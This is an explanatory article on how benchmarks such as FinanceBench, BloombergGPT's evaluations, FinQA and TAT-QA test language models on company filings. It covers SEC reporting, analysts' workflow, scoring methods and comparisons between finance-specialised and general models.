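# Benchmarks for language models on financial disclosures: what FinanceBench, BloombergGPT's evaluations and their successors measure of investment research

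## What does investment research involve, and how can a test measure part of it?

Benchmarks for language models on financial disclosures are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers build from listed companies' published reports. Researchers put the questions to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce its own, and count how often it reads a figure correctly, calculates correctly from it or draws a sound conclusion. One such benchmark is FinanceBench, a collection of questions and answers about company filings. BloombergGPT is a language model that the data company Bloomberg trained on financial text and tested in 2023.

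Investment research means finding, checking and interpreting information about a company in order to forecast its results, value it and advise on a decision. When the decision concerns shares, it is called equity research. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual product as a report of several to tens of pages, which investment banks mostly show only to their clients. Most of the benchmarks start from the raw material for these reports, which is easier to get because much of it is public by law.

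### The documents

Most listed US companies must file an annual report, quarterly reports and reports of significant events with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Anyone can read them on the SEC's EDGAR website.

SEC rules fix the order of topics in the annual report, Form 10-K, as the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains. Item 1 describes the business and Item 1A the main risks, generally in order of importance. Item 7 is management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), where executives give their own account of the year. Item 8 holds the financial statements and the notes that explain them. An independent accountant audits the statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the filing. The SEC does not vouch for its accuracy, though its staff must review every public company's statements at least once every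 three years.

Companies file the shorter Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. It contains similar information in less detail and, according to *How to read a 10-K* (2020), a guide for journalists, is not audited. Companies don't file a 10-Q for the fourth quarter, so an analyst who wants that quarter's revenue usually has to subtract the nine-month figure from the full-year figure. Quarterly filing may become optional. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). The rule was still a proposal on November 24, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits.

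Companies use Form 8-K to report events that cannot wait for the next periodic report, and they must file most 8-Ks within four business days. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* explains the triggers, which include a large acquisition, a change of auditor, a material write-down, and a company's conclusion that investors should no longer rely on its earlier financial statements. Many companies also use an 8-K to publish their earnings release, a press release summarizing the quarter's or year's results. Investors have only this summary until the company files its full statements in the 10-Q or 10-K.

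Shortly after the release, executives usually hold a conference call, where they present the results and then take questions from analysts. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tesla's call for the third quarter of 2024, which had 29 minutes of presentation and 43 of questions. The SEC does not require companies to file a transcript, but analysts read transcripts closely, partly because the answers are less rehearsed than the filing.

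Three financial statements matter most for what follows. The balance sheet shows what the company owns and owes on one day, and it obeys an identity: assets = liabilities + shareholders' equity. The income statement covers a period. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares it to a staircase, with revenue on the top step. Subtracting the cost of the goods sold leaves gross profit, subtracting operating expenses leaves operating income, and subtracting interest and tax leaves net income. Net income divided by the number of shares is earnings per share. The cash flow statement covers the same period but follows the cash, in three parts for operations, investment and financing. The difference is a practical one. A company that buys a $10 million machine pays out the cash at once, while the cost reaches the income statement over several years as depreciation. (There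 is a fourth statement, which tracks changes in shareholders' equity.)

Analysts calculate many of the numbers they use from these statements. Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue, and the price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by earnings per share. Companies may also publish "non-GAAP" figures, which depart from the standard US accounting rules (Generally Accepted Accounting Principles), provided they show how each differs from the official figure. A single 10-K can therefore contain two defensible figures for the same year's profit, which makes test questions harder to write.

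### Eight stages of an analyst's work

CFA Institute, which awards the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, teaches investment research as a sequence. Its *Integration of Financial Statement Analysis Techniques* has six phases, from defining the purpose through collecting, processing and interpreting data to conclusions and follow-up. Its *Equity Valuation* divides the later part further, with separate steps for forecasting, choosing a valuation model and applying the result. Combining the two gives eight stages, narrow enough to match against individual tests.

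1. Finding sources. Filings come first, but analysts also draw on investor days, company visits, talks with management, trade papers, government statistics and surveys of their own, according to CFA Institute's *Introduction to Financial Statement Analysis*.
2. Extracting figures. The analyst copies the relevant numbers into an organised table. Most mistakes here are dull ones: the wrong year, thousands for millions, one division's revenue for the whole company's.
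3. Adjusting the accounts. Reported profit depends on accounting choices and one-off events. CFA Institute's *Equity Research Report Essentials* contains a blunt warning that companies commonly manipulate results to look their best, and tells analysts to read the footnotes for nonrecurring items, off-balance-sheet financing and depreciation policies. The analyst then restates the figures so that like compares with like.
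4. Comparing periods and peers. Ratios put a company beside its own past and beside its rivals. Some belong to one industry, such as revenue per available room for hotels.
5. Forecasting. An analyst can work down from the size of the market and the company's share of it, or up from volumes and prices. The forecasting module of CFA Institute's *Company Analysis* gives four bases for the numbers: past results, historical base rates, management's guidance and the analyst's own discretion. It also recommends considering several scenarios where the risks call for it.
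6. Valuing. An absolute model, usually a discounted cash flow model, adds up the cash a company should generate in future, counting later cash for less. A relative model applies the price-earnings ratio, or a similar multiple, of comparable companies. Since results vary with the model, CFA Institute's guide to research reports advises using more than one.
7. Forming a judgement on risks and recommendation. To recommend buying, the analyst has to explain why the market has the price wrong and what will make it change its mind.
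8. Writing, checking and updating the report. A good report separates fact from opinion and gives the reader enough to criticise the valuation, in the view of CFA Institute. The analyst then repeats the earlier stages as new information arrives.

An invented company, Dunmore Pumps, shows how each stage builds on earlier ones. It has 10 million shares, each trading at $20. The analyst finds its 10-K for 2025 (stage 1) and extracts revenue of $200 million and operating income of $16 million, compared with $180 million and $16.2 million in 2024 (stage 2). A note in the filing mentions a $4 million charge for closing a factory. The closure will not recur, so the analyst adds the charge back and gets an adjusted operating income of $20 million (stage 3). This adjustment turns a fall in operating margin from 9% to 8% into a rise from 9% to 10%, though a rival earns 12% (stage 4).

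The analyst expects 2026 revenue of $220 million at a 10% margin, or $22 million of operating income. After $2 million of interest and 25% tax, $15 million is left, or $1.50 a share (stage 5). Similar companies trade at 16 times next year's earnings, so a Dunmore share should be worth $24 (stage 6), 20% above the market price. Haque and colleagues treat a valuation at least 10% above the price as a "buy", one at least 10% below it as a "sell" and anything between as a "hold", so Dunmore is a buy. One risk is that a single customer buys a large proportion of the pumps. If revenue stays at $200 million and the margin slips to 9%, the same calculation values the share at $19.20 (stage 7). The analyst publishes the buy recommendation with that warning. In spring the first 10-Q shows revenue of $50 million, compared with the forecast's implied $55 million or so. The analyst cuts the year's forecast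 to $200 million at the original 10% margin, which lowers the valuation to $21.60. That is 8% above the share price, still $20, so the recommendation becomes hold (stage 8).

If the analyst had skipped the adjustment and used the reported 8% margin in the first forecast, the valuation would have been $18.72 and the first recommendation would have been hold. The arithmetic in every later step would still have been correct, so a test that checks only the final sum, or only the extraction, would miss the mistake.

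### How a benchmark scores an answer

Each item in a simple benchmark has a question, a reference answer that its makers recorded as correct, and a rule for scoring the model's answer against it. For example, the question might be "What was Dunmore's operating margin in 2025?" and the reference answer 8%. If the question didn't specify reported or adjusted figures, a model that noticed the factory closure and answered 10% would have done the better analysis but been marked wrong. Careful question writers do specify, but they then make a decision that an analyst would have had to make. Whoever writes the question has also already done CFA Institute's first phase, working out what to ask.

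The strictest scoring rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. If the reference is "8%", the answer "eight per cent" fails. Test makers often relax the rule by ignoring symbols or allowing for rounding. Exact match is easy to run and reproduce, and it works acceptably for single numbers and labels.

Some tasks have many small answers, such as marking every company name in a filing. Test makers usually score these with F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's labels are right) and recall (how many of the right labels it found):

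F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a passage has ten company names and a model marks eight phrases, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75 (six of eight) and its recall is 0.60 (six of ten). F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.67. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a model gains little by marking every phrase.

Neither rule works for a paragraph of explanation, since two good answers may share hardly a phrase. One solution is a model judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer is correct. It can accept "operating profit was eight cents on each dollar of sales" where exact match would not. But the judge is the same sort of system as the one under test and may share its weaknesses. Haque and colleagues checked their judges before relying on them. Eight experts graded AI-written research reports on eight companies, and three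 models graded the same reports under the same guidance. Across pairs of reports, GPT-5's gradings matched the experts' 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 54% and Claude Sonnet 4's 31%. The check was small and all three models are now old, but the spread is wide enough that a model judge's scores mean little until someone has compared its grading with people's.

Having experts grade everything instead is slow. In the same study, one grader spent something like tens of hours on a single report. Many newer tests therefore break the expert's opinion into a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model judge can mark one at a time. A rubric for the Dunmore report might give one point for adding back the $4 million charge, one for justifying the multiple of 16 and one for naming the dependence on a single customer, so a report with a good valuation and no risk section would still earn two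 out of three. Partial credit is fairer to long work, but it moves much of the judgement into the choice of criteria, and a sound point earns no credit if the rubric's writers did not think of it.

The stages a benchmark can test depend largely on its scoring rule. Questions that involve extracting figures (stage 2) or comparing periods (stage 4) usually have one right answer when the test is written, so they can be scored by exact match, which helps explain why test makers began with them. A forecast (stage 5) has no right answer until the company reports, so graders must either wait or test the model on past periods. Recommendations (stage 7) are even harder to score, because two competent analysts can disagree about Dunmore and both have good reasons.

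### What the model has to work with

A score also depends on what information the model is given. The model answers a closed-book question from memory, while an open-book question comes with documents. A 10-K can run to hundreds of pages, so many systems use retrieval, a search step that picks passages from a document store and passes them to the model with the question. Retrieval for the Dunmore question should return the 2025 income statement. If it returns the 2024 one, the model will probably answer 9%, which looks like a reading error but is a search error. To separate the two, researchers sometimes use an oracle setting, in which they give the model the exact pages that contain the evidence.

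An agent is a language model that works in steps, uses tools and does its own searching. Asked to value Dunmore, it might look up the 10-K in a filings database, put the figures in a spreadsheet, notice that it needs the rivals' multiples and go back to search for those. The research agents in the study by Haque and colleagues work through a loop of planning, searching, reading, extracting, combining and verifying. This is much closer to an analyst's day than answering a question with a page attached, but it is harder to score because an agent can go wrong at any step and sometimes recovers. Its output also varies from one run to the next, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends running several attempts at each task, which it calls trials.

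A model's harness is the software that supplies its instructions, tools and documents. A model with a calculator and a filings search will score very differently from an identical copy with neither on the same questions. Anthropic found that harness design substantially affected how well agents did in long-running programming work, and there is no obvious reason for finance to be an exception. Published scores do not always come with a full description of the harness, so comparing figures from different laboratories is risky. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still collecting comments on draft guidance for running such tests, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

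## What did BloombergGPT's evaluations test?

Bloomberg published the prompts and scoring rules behind BloombergGPT's tests, so readers can see how far those choices shaped the scores. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The training collection held 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and 345 billion of general text, and training stopped after 569 billion of these tokens. Most of the financial text came from web pages, and company filings supplied only 14 billion tokens, about 2% of the collection.

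Wu and colleagues tested whether training on financial text would make a model better at financial tasks without harming its general ability. They compared BloombergGPT with three general models that they could run themselves: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). The financial tests were five public tasks and twelve internal ones that Bloomberg made from its own data. The prompts followed six patterns, and each prompt gave some solved examples and then the new item, without describing the task.

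| Task and data | Prompt, after the text itself | Source of the labels | Solved examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Financial PhraseBank) | "what is the sentiment?" | 16 people with business training, by majority | 5 | Weighted F1 |
| Sentiment towards a named target (FiQA, five internal sets) | "what is the sentiment on" the target? | FiQA: numerical scores converted to labels. Internal: two annotators and a tie-breaker | 5 | Weighted F1 |
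| Headline classification (gold news) | A yes/no question, e.g. whether the headline mentions a rising price | Three subject experts, by consensus | 5 | Weighted F1, averaged over nine questions |
| Entity recognition (public agreements, seven internal sets) | "Extract named entity:" | Annotated names of people, places and organisations | 20 | F1 |
| Entity recognition with ticker linking (the same seven internal sets) | "Extract ticker:" | An automatic linking system | 20 | F1 |
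| ConvFinQA | The question, after a report excerpt and the earlier questions with their answers | The data set's makers | 1 whole conversation | Exact match |

Weighted F1 is the average of a separate F1 for each label, with commoner labels counting for more. In the tasks with fixed labels, the models didn't write anything. Wu and colleagues calculated the probability that a model assigned to each possible label α after the prompt s, and took the highest. They tried three versions of this:

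- the plain probability, p(α | s);
- p(α | s) / p(α | "Answer:"), which corrects for a label that the model favours whatever the sentence;
- p(α | s) / len(α), which corrects for the label's length in tokens.

They then reported whichever version gave each model its best score on each task, which probably lifts all the scores a little.

### The public tasks

Four of the five public tasks came from FLUE (Financial Language Understanding Evaluation), which Shah, Chawla and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When FLUE Meets FLANG* alongside their own finance model. FLUE covers five kinds of task. Wu and colleagues used its two sentiment sets, its headline set and its entity recognition set. They left out question answering and structure boundary detection, and added ConvFinQA. *PIXIU* (2023), which introduced a rival finance model and benchmark, criticised FLUE for having no task that involves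 predicting share prices.

The oldest set is the Financial PhraseBank. Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, sampled about 5,000 sentences from English-language news on companies listed in Helsinki. Sixteen people, 13 of them master's students, judged from the sentence alone whether it was good, bad or neutral news for the share price. Each sentence received between five and eight labels. On 150 sentences that all sixteen labelled, two annotators agreed about 75% of the time on average. They hardly ever confused good news with bad, but they had trouble telling good news from neutral, which Malo and colleagues attributed to "company glitter", the upbeat tone in which companies describe routine events. Wu and colleagues used every sentence on which more than half of the annotators agreed, and held back 970 for the test.

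In a typical item, the Finnish company Cargotec wins orders worth €10 million, and the right answer is "positive". The item appears on the page of a later competition, FinRL Contest's *Task 2 FinGPT Agents in Real Life*. An analyst would want to know how €10 million compares with Cargotec's usual orders, but the annotators were told not to use outside knowledge.

FiQA began as a contest at a 2018 web conference. Maia, Handschuh and colleagues (2018), in *WWW'18 Open Challenge*, supplied headlines and short social media posts, each with a target and a sentiment score from −1 to 1, and entrants had to predict the score. Wu and colleagues turned this into a three-way choice by labelling scores below −0.1 negative, scores of 0.1 or more positive and the rest neutral. They chose the cut-offs by looking through the data. Only 18 of their 235 test items were neutral.

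The headline task is about gold rather than companies. Sinha and Khandait (2020), in *Impact of News on the Commodity Market*, collected 11,412 gold headlines from 2000 to 2019, and three annotators marked each one for nine properties, such as whether it concerned the price, whether the price was rising, and whether it compared gold with another asset. "Gold prices to trade higher today: Angel Commodities" counts as a headline about price, a rising price and the future. Agreement among the annotators was very high, as one would expect when most of the answers can be read directly from the headline.

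The entity recognition set comes from eight financial agreements that companies attached to their SEC filings, with about 55,000 words in all. Wu and colleagues dropped every sentence that contained no name, as well as a vague "miscellaneous" category, which left 98 test sentences with 311 names.

ConvFinQA is the only public task with numbers in it. It consists of chains of questions about the text and tables in S&P 500 companies' earnings reports. For a hypothetical company, Dunmore Pumps, a chain might go from 2025 revenue to 2024 revenue to the growth between them. Wu and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each question before the next one. A model that misread 2024 revenue as $108 million would be given the correct $180 million before calculating growth, so its mistake would not carry into later steps as it would in an analyst's spreadsheet.

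| Public task | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT | BLOOM | Commonest answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank | 51.07 | 44.64 | 48.67 | 50.25 | 44 |
| FiQA | 75.07 | 50.59 | 51.60 | 53.12 | 45 |
| Headlines | 82.20 | 73.22 | 79.41 | 76.51 | 76 |
| Entity recognition | 60.82 | 60.98 | 57.49 | 55.56 | – |
| ConvFinQA | 43.41 | 30.06 | 27.88 | 36.31 | – |
| Average | 62.51 | 51.90 | 53.01 | 54.35 | – |

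BloombergGPT scored highest on four of the five tasks and slightly below GPT-NeoX on the fifth. It outscored the other models in 93% of head-to-head comparisons.

The last column gives the score of a program that ignores the text and always picks the most common label. These scores are not in the BloombergGPT paper but follow from the label counts that Wu and colleagues published. In the PhraseBank test, 577 of the 970 sentences are neutral, so answering "neutral" every time has a precision of 0.595 and a recall of 1 on that label, for an F1 of 0.746. The other two labels score zero, so the weighted F1 is 0.595 × 0.746, or about 44 out of 100, close to GPT-NeoX's 44.64. On the headlines, giving the most common answer to each of the nine questions scores about 76, more than GPT-NeoX and nearly as much as BLOOM.

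Compared with a baseline that always gives the same answer, the public results are less uniform than the averages suggest. BloombergGPT had a real lead on FiQA, where the other models barely beat that baseline, and a respectable lead on ConvFinQA. No model did much better than the baseline on the PhraseBank, and a score of 82 on the headlines task is less impressive than it sounds.

### Bloomberg's internal tasks

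Wu and colleagues regarded the internal tests as closest to the model's intended use. Five of the twelve were sentiment tasks, covering company news, social media posts about companies, transcripts of company press conferences, news about companies' environmental and social policies, and news about countries. In the first three, annotators judged whether a passage was likely to raise or lower investors' long-term confidence in the company. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company cutting 10,000 jobs, which is bad news in general but may be good news to a shareholder. Two annotators labelled each item, a third broke ties, and the team threw out ambiguous cases.

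The other seven were entity recognition tasks, one for each type of text: two Bloomberg news wires, outside news, headlines, transcripts, social media and filings. Wu and colleagues then reused these seven sets with a different instruction, asking the model to give the stock ticker of each company mentioned instead of copying out the names. The correct answer for a sentence about Apple and Intel would be AAPL and INTC. The task requires identifying which company each name refers to and recalling its ticker.

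| Internal task | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, average of five | 62.47 | 29.23 | 35.76 | 33.39 |
| Entity recognition, average of seven | 62.63 | 59.75 | 58.09 | 64.83 |
| Entity recognition, filings only | 58.84 | 59.26 | 59.01 | 64.88 |
| Ticker linking, average of seven | 64.83 | 39.26 | 58.79 | 45.43 |
| Ticker linking, filings only | 66.67 | 31.70 | 65.63 | 42.93 |

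BloombergGPT's lead on sentiment is very large, but part of it reflects how badly the other models did. With three labels, always choosing the most common one earns a weighted F1 of at least 16.7, however the labels are distributed. GPT-NeoX scored 14.17 on company news and 13.45 on country news, and BLOOM scored 16.06 on country news. All three scores are below that baseline, which suggests that the models had not learned the task from five examples. On social media posts, where OPT clearly had learned it, BloombergGPT led by only 72.40 to 71.36.

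BLOOM, which has more than three times as many parameters as BloombergGPT, beat it at entity recognition on average and on six of the seven datasets. Wu and colleagues treated these tests as exploratory because the right answer depends heavily on conventions that the prompt doesn't state. In a headline that begins "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter", for example, conventions determine whether the model should mark Bloomberg, which is only the news source, and whether the name is "Mr. Musk" or "Musk". Twenty examples in the prompt may not make these conventions clear.

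Ticker linking is better evidence that financial training helps, because the task depends largely on financial knowledge. BloombergGPT averaged 64.83, six points above OPT. It led on every type of text except social media, where posts often already include the ticker, so there is nothing to link.

### Predicting the text of filings

Before any of these tasks, Wu and colleagues ran a more basic test of how well each model predicted financial documents written after its training data ended. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. Adding up the losses over a document and dividing by its length in bytes gives bits per byte, where lower is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the models comparable, because each splits text into tokens differently.

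BloombergGPT predicted every type of document better than the other three models, and the gap was widest on filings. Wu and colleagues called the result mainly a sanity check. They thought the gap on filings arose because filings usually circulate as PDFs, which common public training datasets leave out.

BloombergGPT's advantage in predicting the text of filings hardly carried over to the tasks. On the internal filings set, it came last of the four models in entity recognition, though only BLOOM was clearly ahead, and it beat OPT by a single point in ticker linking. Being better at predicting a filing's text apparently doesn't help much with identifying the names in it. A test with longer passages and more figures might have shown a benefit, but Bloomberg didn't run one.

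### What the design could not show

The items in the internal filings test averaged about 32 tokens, roughly a sentence, and were chosen because they contained a name. An analyst's difficulty with a whole 10-K is mostly finding the right table and noticing the footnote that changes how to read it, which items this short can't test.

The ticker labels have a different weakness. Wu and colleagues produced them by running an entity-linking program over the documents, so the scores measured agreement with that program. If the program missed a company, a model that correctly named its ticker lost precision.

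The comparison models limit what one can conclude about specialisation. BloombergGPT and the three models it was compared with were all base models, trained to continue text but not tuned to follow instructions. The comparison was fair in that sense, but it could not show how BloombergGPT would fare against a tuned general model such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022. Wu and colleagues also left out the scores of small models that other researchers had each trained for one task, saying that the set-ups differed.

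BloombergGPT's evaluations also excluded chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, because such techniques might help some models and not others. The exclusion probably matters little for sentiment labels but a good deal for ConvFinQA, where the model had to produce the result of a calculation without writing out any working.

Only ConvFinQA went beyond stage 2 (extracting figures) of the eight stages of an analyst's work, because some of its questions are about changes between years (stage 4). Entity recognition and ticker linking identify the company a passage is about, which comes before extracting figures. Sentiment labelling sorts news and hardly belongs to any stage. No task involved adjusting the accounts, forecasting or valuation.

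Wu and colleagues also published some unscored samples of more practical work. One set turned plain requests, such as the price and market value of Apple, into Bloomberg Query Language, the code customers use to fetch data from Bloomberg's terminal. Another tested recall of chief executives' names. BloombergGPT correctly gave Greg Becker for Silicon Valley Bank, while GPT-NeoX named other people. These tasks are probably closer to what Bloomberg wanted the model for than classifying headlines about gold, but a handful of chosen samples can't support a comparison between models.

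The evaluations also included 42 general tests, to check that training on financial text had not hurt the model's general performance. BloombergGPT usually beat GPT-NeoX and OPT and came close to BLOOM. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 39.18, compared with 39.13 for BLOOM and a published 43.9 for GPT-3. These scores come from an early generation of models.

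### GPT-4 on the same tasks

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) made the missing comparison the same year by testing both models on the five public tasks and three others. The table gives their scores, rounded to whole numbers, with the same number of solved examples that Bloomberg used, except on ConvFinQA, where they were given none.

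| Public task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| FiQA | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Headlines | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Entity recognition | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| ConvFinQA | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task compared except entity recognition, and on ConvFinQA it was 33 points ahead. The comparison is inexact because Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, drew slightly different test items and used six headline questions instead of nine. The four-point gap on headlines therefore means little. The PhraseBank had also been public for a decade, so some of it may have been in GPT-4's training data. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap on ConvFinQA. Human experts scored 89 on that task, still above GPT-4.

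Li and colleagues suggested that the general models did better because they were larger. Instruction tuning is at least as plausible a reason, but the study can't separate the two effects because OpenAI's models differed from Bloomberg's in size, instruction tuning and training data.

They also found that GPT-4 scored 86 on the PhraseBank sentences with majority agreement and 97 on those where every annotator had agreed, so most of its errors were on sentences that the annotators had disagreed about. In entity recognition, a simple statistical tagger scored 83 when trained on agreements similar to those in the test and 17 when trained on general news. That gap probably has more to do with how the data sets were worded and labelled than with any understanding of finance. In another task, models had to name the relation between two entities in sentences from 10-Ks and 10-Qs, choosing from 22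 types. GPT-4 scored 47, against 56 for a small model trained on the task.

Li and colleagues also tried the chain-of-thought prompting that Bloomberg had ruled out. On FinQA, the single-question relative of ConvFinQA, it raised GPT-4's score from 69 to 78 and ChatGPT's from 49 to 64, so BloombergGPT might also have scored higher with it. Nobody outside Bloomberg could check, because the company released neither the model nor its data. *FinGPT* (2023), which presented an open alternative, put the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million and warned that such a model would quickly become outdated.

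The FinRL Contest later used all five public tasks, with 150 questions from each, to compare entrants' models with BloombergGPT, and according to its page many open models now do better. However, the contest made the entity task much easier. It gives models the name and asks only whether it is a person, a place or an organisation, so they don't have to find the names, and the scores on this task can't be compared with Bloomberg's. *Finance Language Model Evaluation (FLaME)* (Matlin, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025), a successor to FLUE from a team that includes one of FLUE's makers, tested 23 models on 20 financial language tasks.

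### Specialised and general models since 2025

Few developers now repeat Bloomberg's approach of training a financial model from scratch. They usually fine-tune an existing general model, which means training it further on financial material. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) argues that the general model brings broad knowledge and that a careful fine-tune can beat a much larger model on a specific task. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) provides the fullest evidence for fine-tuning. It reports that its finance models clearly outperformed general reasoning models such as Qwen3 on financial tests, one of which, Finova, was the developers' own. The 32-billion-parameter version also kept its general skills, scoring 93.80 on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

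Other comparisons are less favourable to finance-tuned models. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests whether models can find errors planted in financial documents. Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored an F1 of 15.81, higher than its general-purpose base model. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 39.99. The study concludes that the base model largely limits what fine-tuning can achieve, and that training on neighbouring tasks such as question answering doesn't teach a model to find errors. The comparison supports the first conclusion only indirectly, since nobody had fine-tuned Qwen3 for finance in the same way. In *FinChain* (2025), a test of step-by-step financial reasoning, leading general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed fairly evenly across twelve areas of finance, while the finance-tuned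 models did not.

The most direct comparison is *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), which tested how well finance-specialised and general models used filings to predict share returns over two horizons. The measure was the information coefficient, roughly the correlation between predicted and actual returns, where zero means no skill. On one horizon the specialised group had a small but statistically reliable lead of 0.006 to 0.013, depending on what other information the models received. On the other horizon the groups did not reliably differ. General Qwen models had all the best individual scores, and on the first horizon the specialised Fino1-14B trailed the general Qwen2.5-14B under every information setting.

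Bloomberg's hypothesis has held up in a narrow form. Financial training often improves a given model but doesn't reliably make it better than the next general one. Anyone choosing a model in 2026 may still prefer a specialised one for its price or because it can run in-house. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ant Group's Free Finance AI Model Lands on the Efficiency Frontier* (2026) made that case for Ling-3.0-flash-Fin, which banks can run on their own machines without paying per query. The model scored 24 on the Finance and Accounting Index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that rated it among the most capable models for its active size.

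## How were arithmetic questions built from excerpts of company reports?

ConvFinQA, the only one of Bloomberg's public tests with numbers in it, was based on an earlier data set called FinQA. Later test makers reused FinQA's questions, its source pages or its way of recording an answer. In nearly all of these tests, the model gets a short excerpt from a company's report and a question, and usually has to pick out the right numbers and calculate with them.

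### FinQA's pages and question writers

For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven US-based finance professionals, such as certified accountants and MBAs, through the freelancing site Upwork. In about eight weeks, these professionals wrote 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages from S&P 500 companies' earnings reports, at roughly $2 a question. Many ordinary crowd workers had been unable to do the task in a preliminary study.

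The pages came from FinTabNet, an existing collection of reports from 1999 to 2019 with the location of each table marked. Chen and colleagues kept only pages with at most one table and dropped tables with more than 20 rows or nested headings, which left 12,719 pages. These filters removed much of what makes real filings hard to read, though they were reasonable for the models of 2021. Experts could write up to two questions per page, or skip a page if they couldn't think of a meaningful question.

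Each expert also marked the sentences and table rows that supply the numbers, and wrote the calculation as a program of at most five steps. Each step applies one of ten operations. Six work on individual numbers (add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power, and test whether one is greater than another), and four find the sum, average, maximum or minimum of a table row.

Chen and colleagues asked for programs because people who work in finance need to see how someone reached a figure. Programs also let a model write the steps and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. Models of that time were poor at arithmetic, and a version of the team's own model that wrote the answer instead of a program got 0.3% of the questions right.

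### From table cells to an answer

One item uses a page from an annual report by Garmin, the maker of navigation devices. A table on the page gives the average fair value of the stock options that Garmin granted, $20.01 in 2006 and $9.48 in 2005. The text gives the total fair value of the shares that vested in each year (that is, became fully the employees' own): $9,413 and $8,249, presumably in thousands. The question asks how the number of vested shares changed from 2005 to 2006. That number isn't on the page, so the program has to derive it:

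1. divide(9413, 20.01) = 470.4
2. divide(8249, 9.48) = 870.1
3. subtract(#0, #1) = −399.7

The symbols #0 and #1 stand for the results of the first two steps. To write this program, a model has to take the prices from the table and the totals from the text, match them by year, and divide each total value by the value per share to get a number of shares. An accountant might object that shares vesting in 2006 mostly come from earlier grants at other prices, but a response that gave this objection instead of a calculation would score zero.

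Most items are simpler, with about 59% of the programs having one step and only 8% having three or more. Division makes up 45% of the operations because analysts use many ratios. The table alone is enough for 62% of the questions, and 14% need both table and text. Of the stages of an analyst's work, FinQA covers extracting figures (stage 2) and comparing them (stage 4).

### The right result and the right steps

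Because the reference answers include programs, FinQA has two scores. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's program produces the right result. Program accuracy is the share for which the steps are also right. To check the steps, Chen and colleagues replace the numbers with symbols and test whether the model's program is mathematically equivalent to the reference program, so add(a, b) counts the same as add(b, a).

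One of their error cases shows the difference. A company had 762 thousand unvested shares in 2009 and 713 thousand in 2010, with an average value of $42 each in both years, and the question asks for the percentage change in their total value. (The unit is again a guess, but it doesn't affect the answer.) The reference program multiplies shares by value for each year and then calculates the change, which is −6.4%. The model calculated only the change in the number of shares, which is also −6.4%. Execution accuracy counts this as correct, but program accuracy does not. The shortcut worked only because the value per share stayed at $42. If it had risen to $45 in 2010, the total value would have increased by 0.3%, but the model's program would still have given −6.4%.

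Under program accuracy, a model can lose the point for a sound method. If a table prints both a total and its parts, for example, the model may add up the parts where the expert read off the total. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that execution accuracy tends to overestimate a model's performance and program accuracy tends to underestimate it.

Two outside professionals answered a sample of 200 questions and averaged 91.2% execution accuracy and 87.5% program accuracy. Crowd workers scored 50.7% and 48.2%. The best model, FinQANet, selected the three most relevant sentences or table rows on the page and then wrote a program from them. It scored 61.2% and 58.9%. Its execution accuracy fell to 22.8% on questions that needed more than two steps.

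### Units and follow-up questions

*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) is a larger test, published a few months before FinQA. It has 16,552 questions on 2,757 excerpts from 182 financial reports. Each excerpt is a table with at least two paragraphs that describe or add to it. About 30 students of finance and similar subjects wrote the questions, at least six per excerpt. Zhu and colleagues encouraged them to write questions that people without much financial knowledge could answer.

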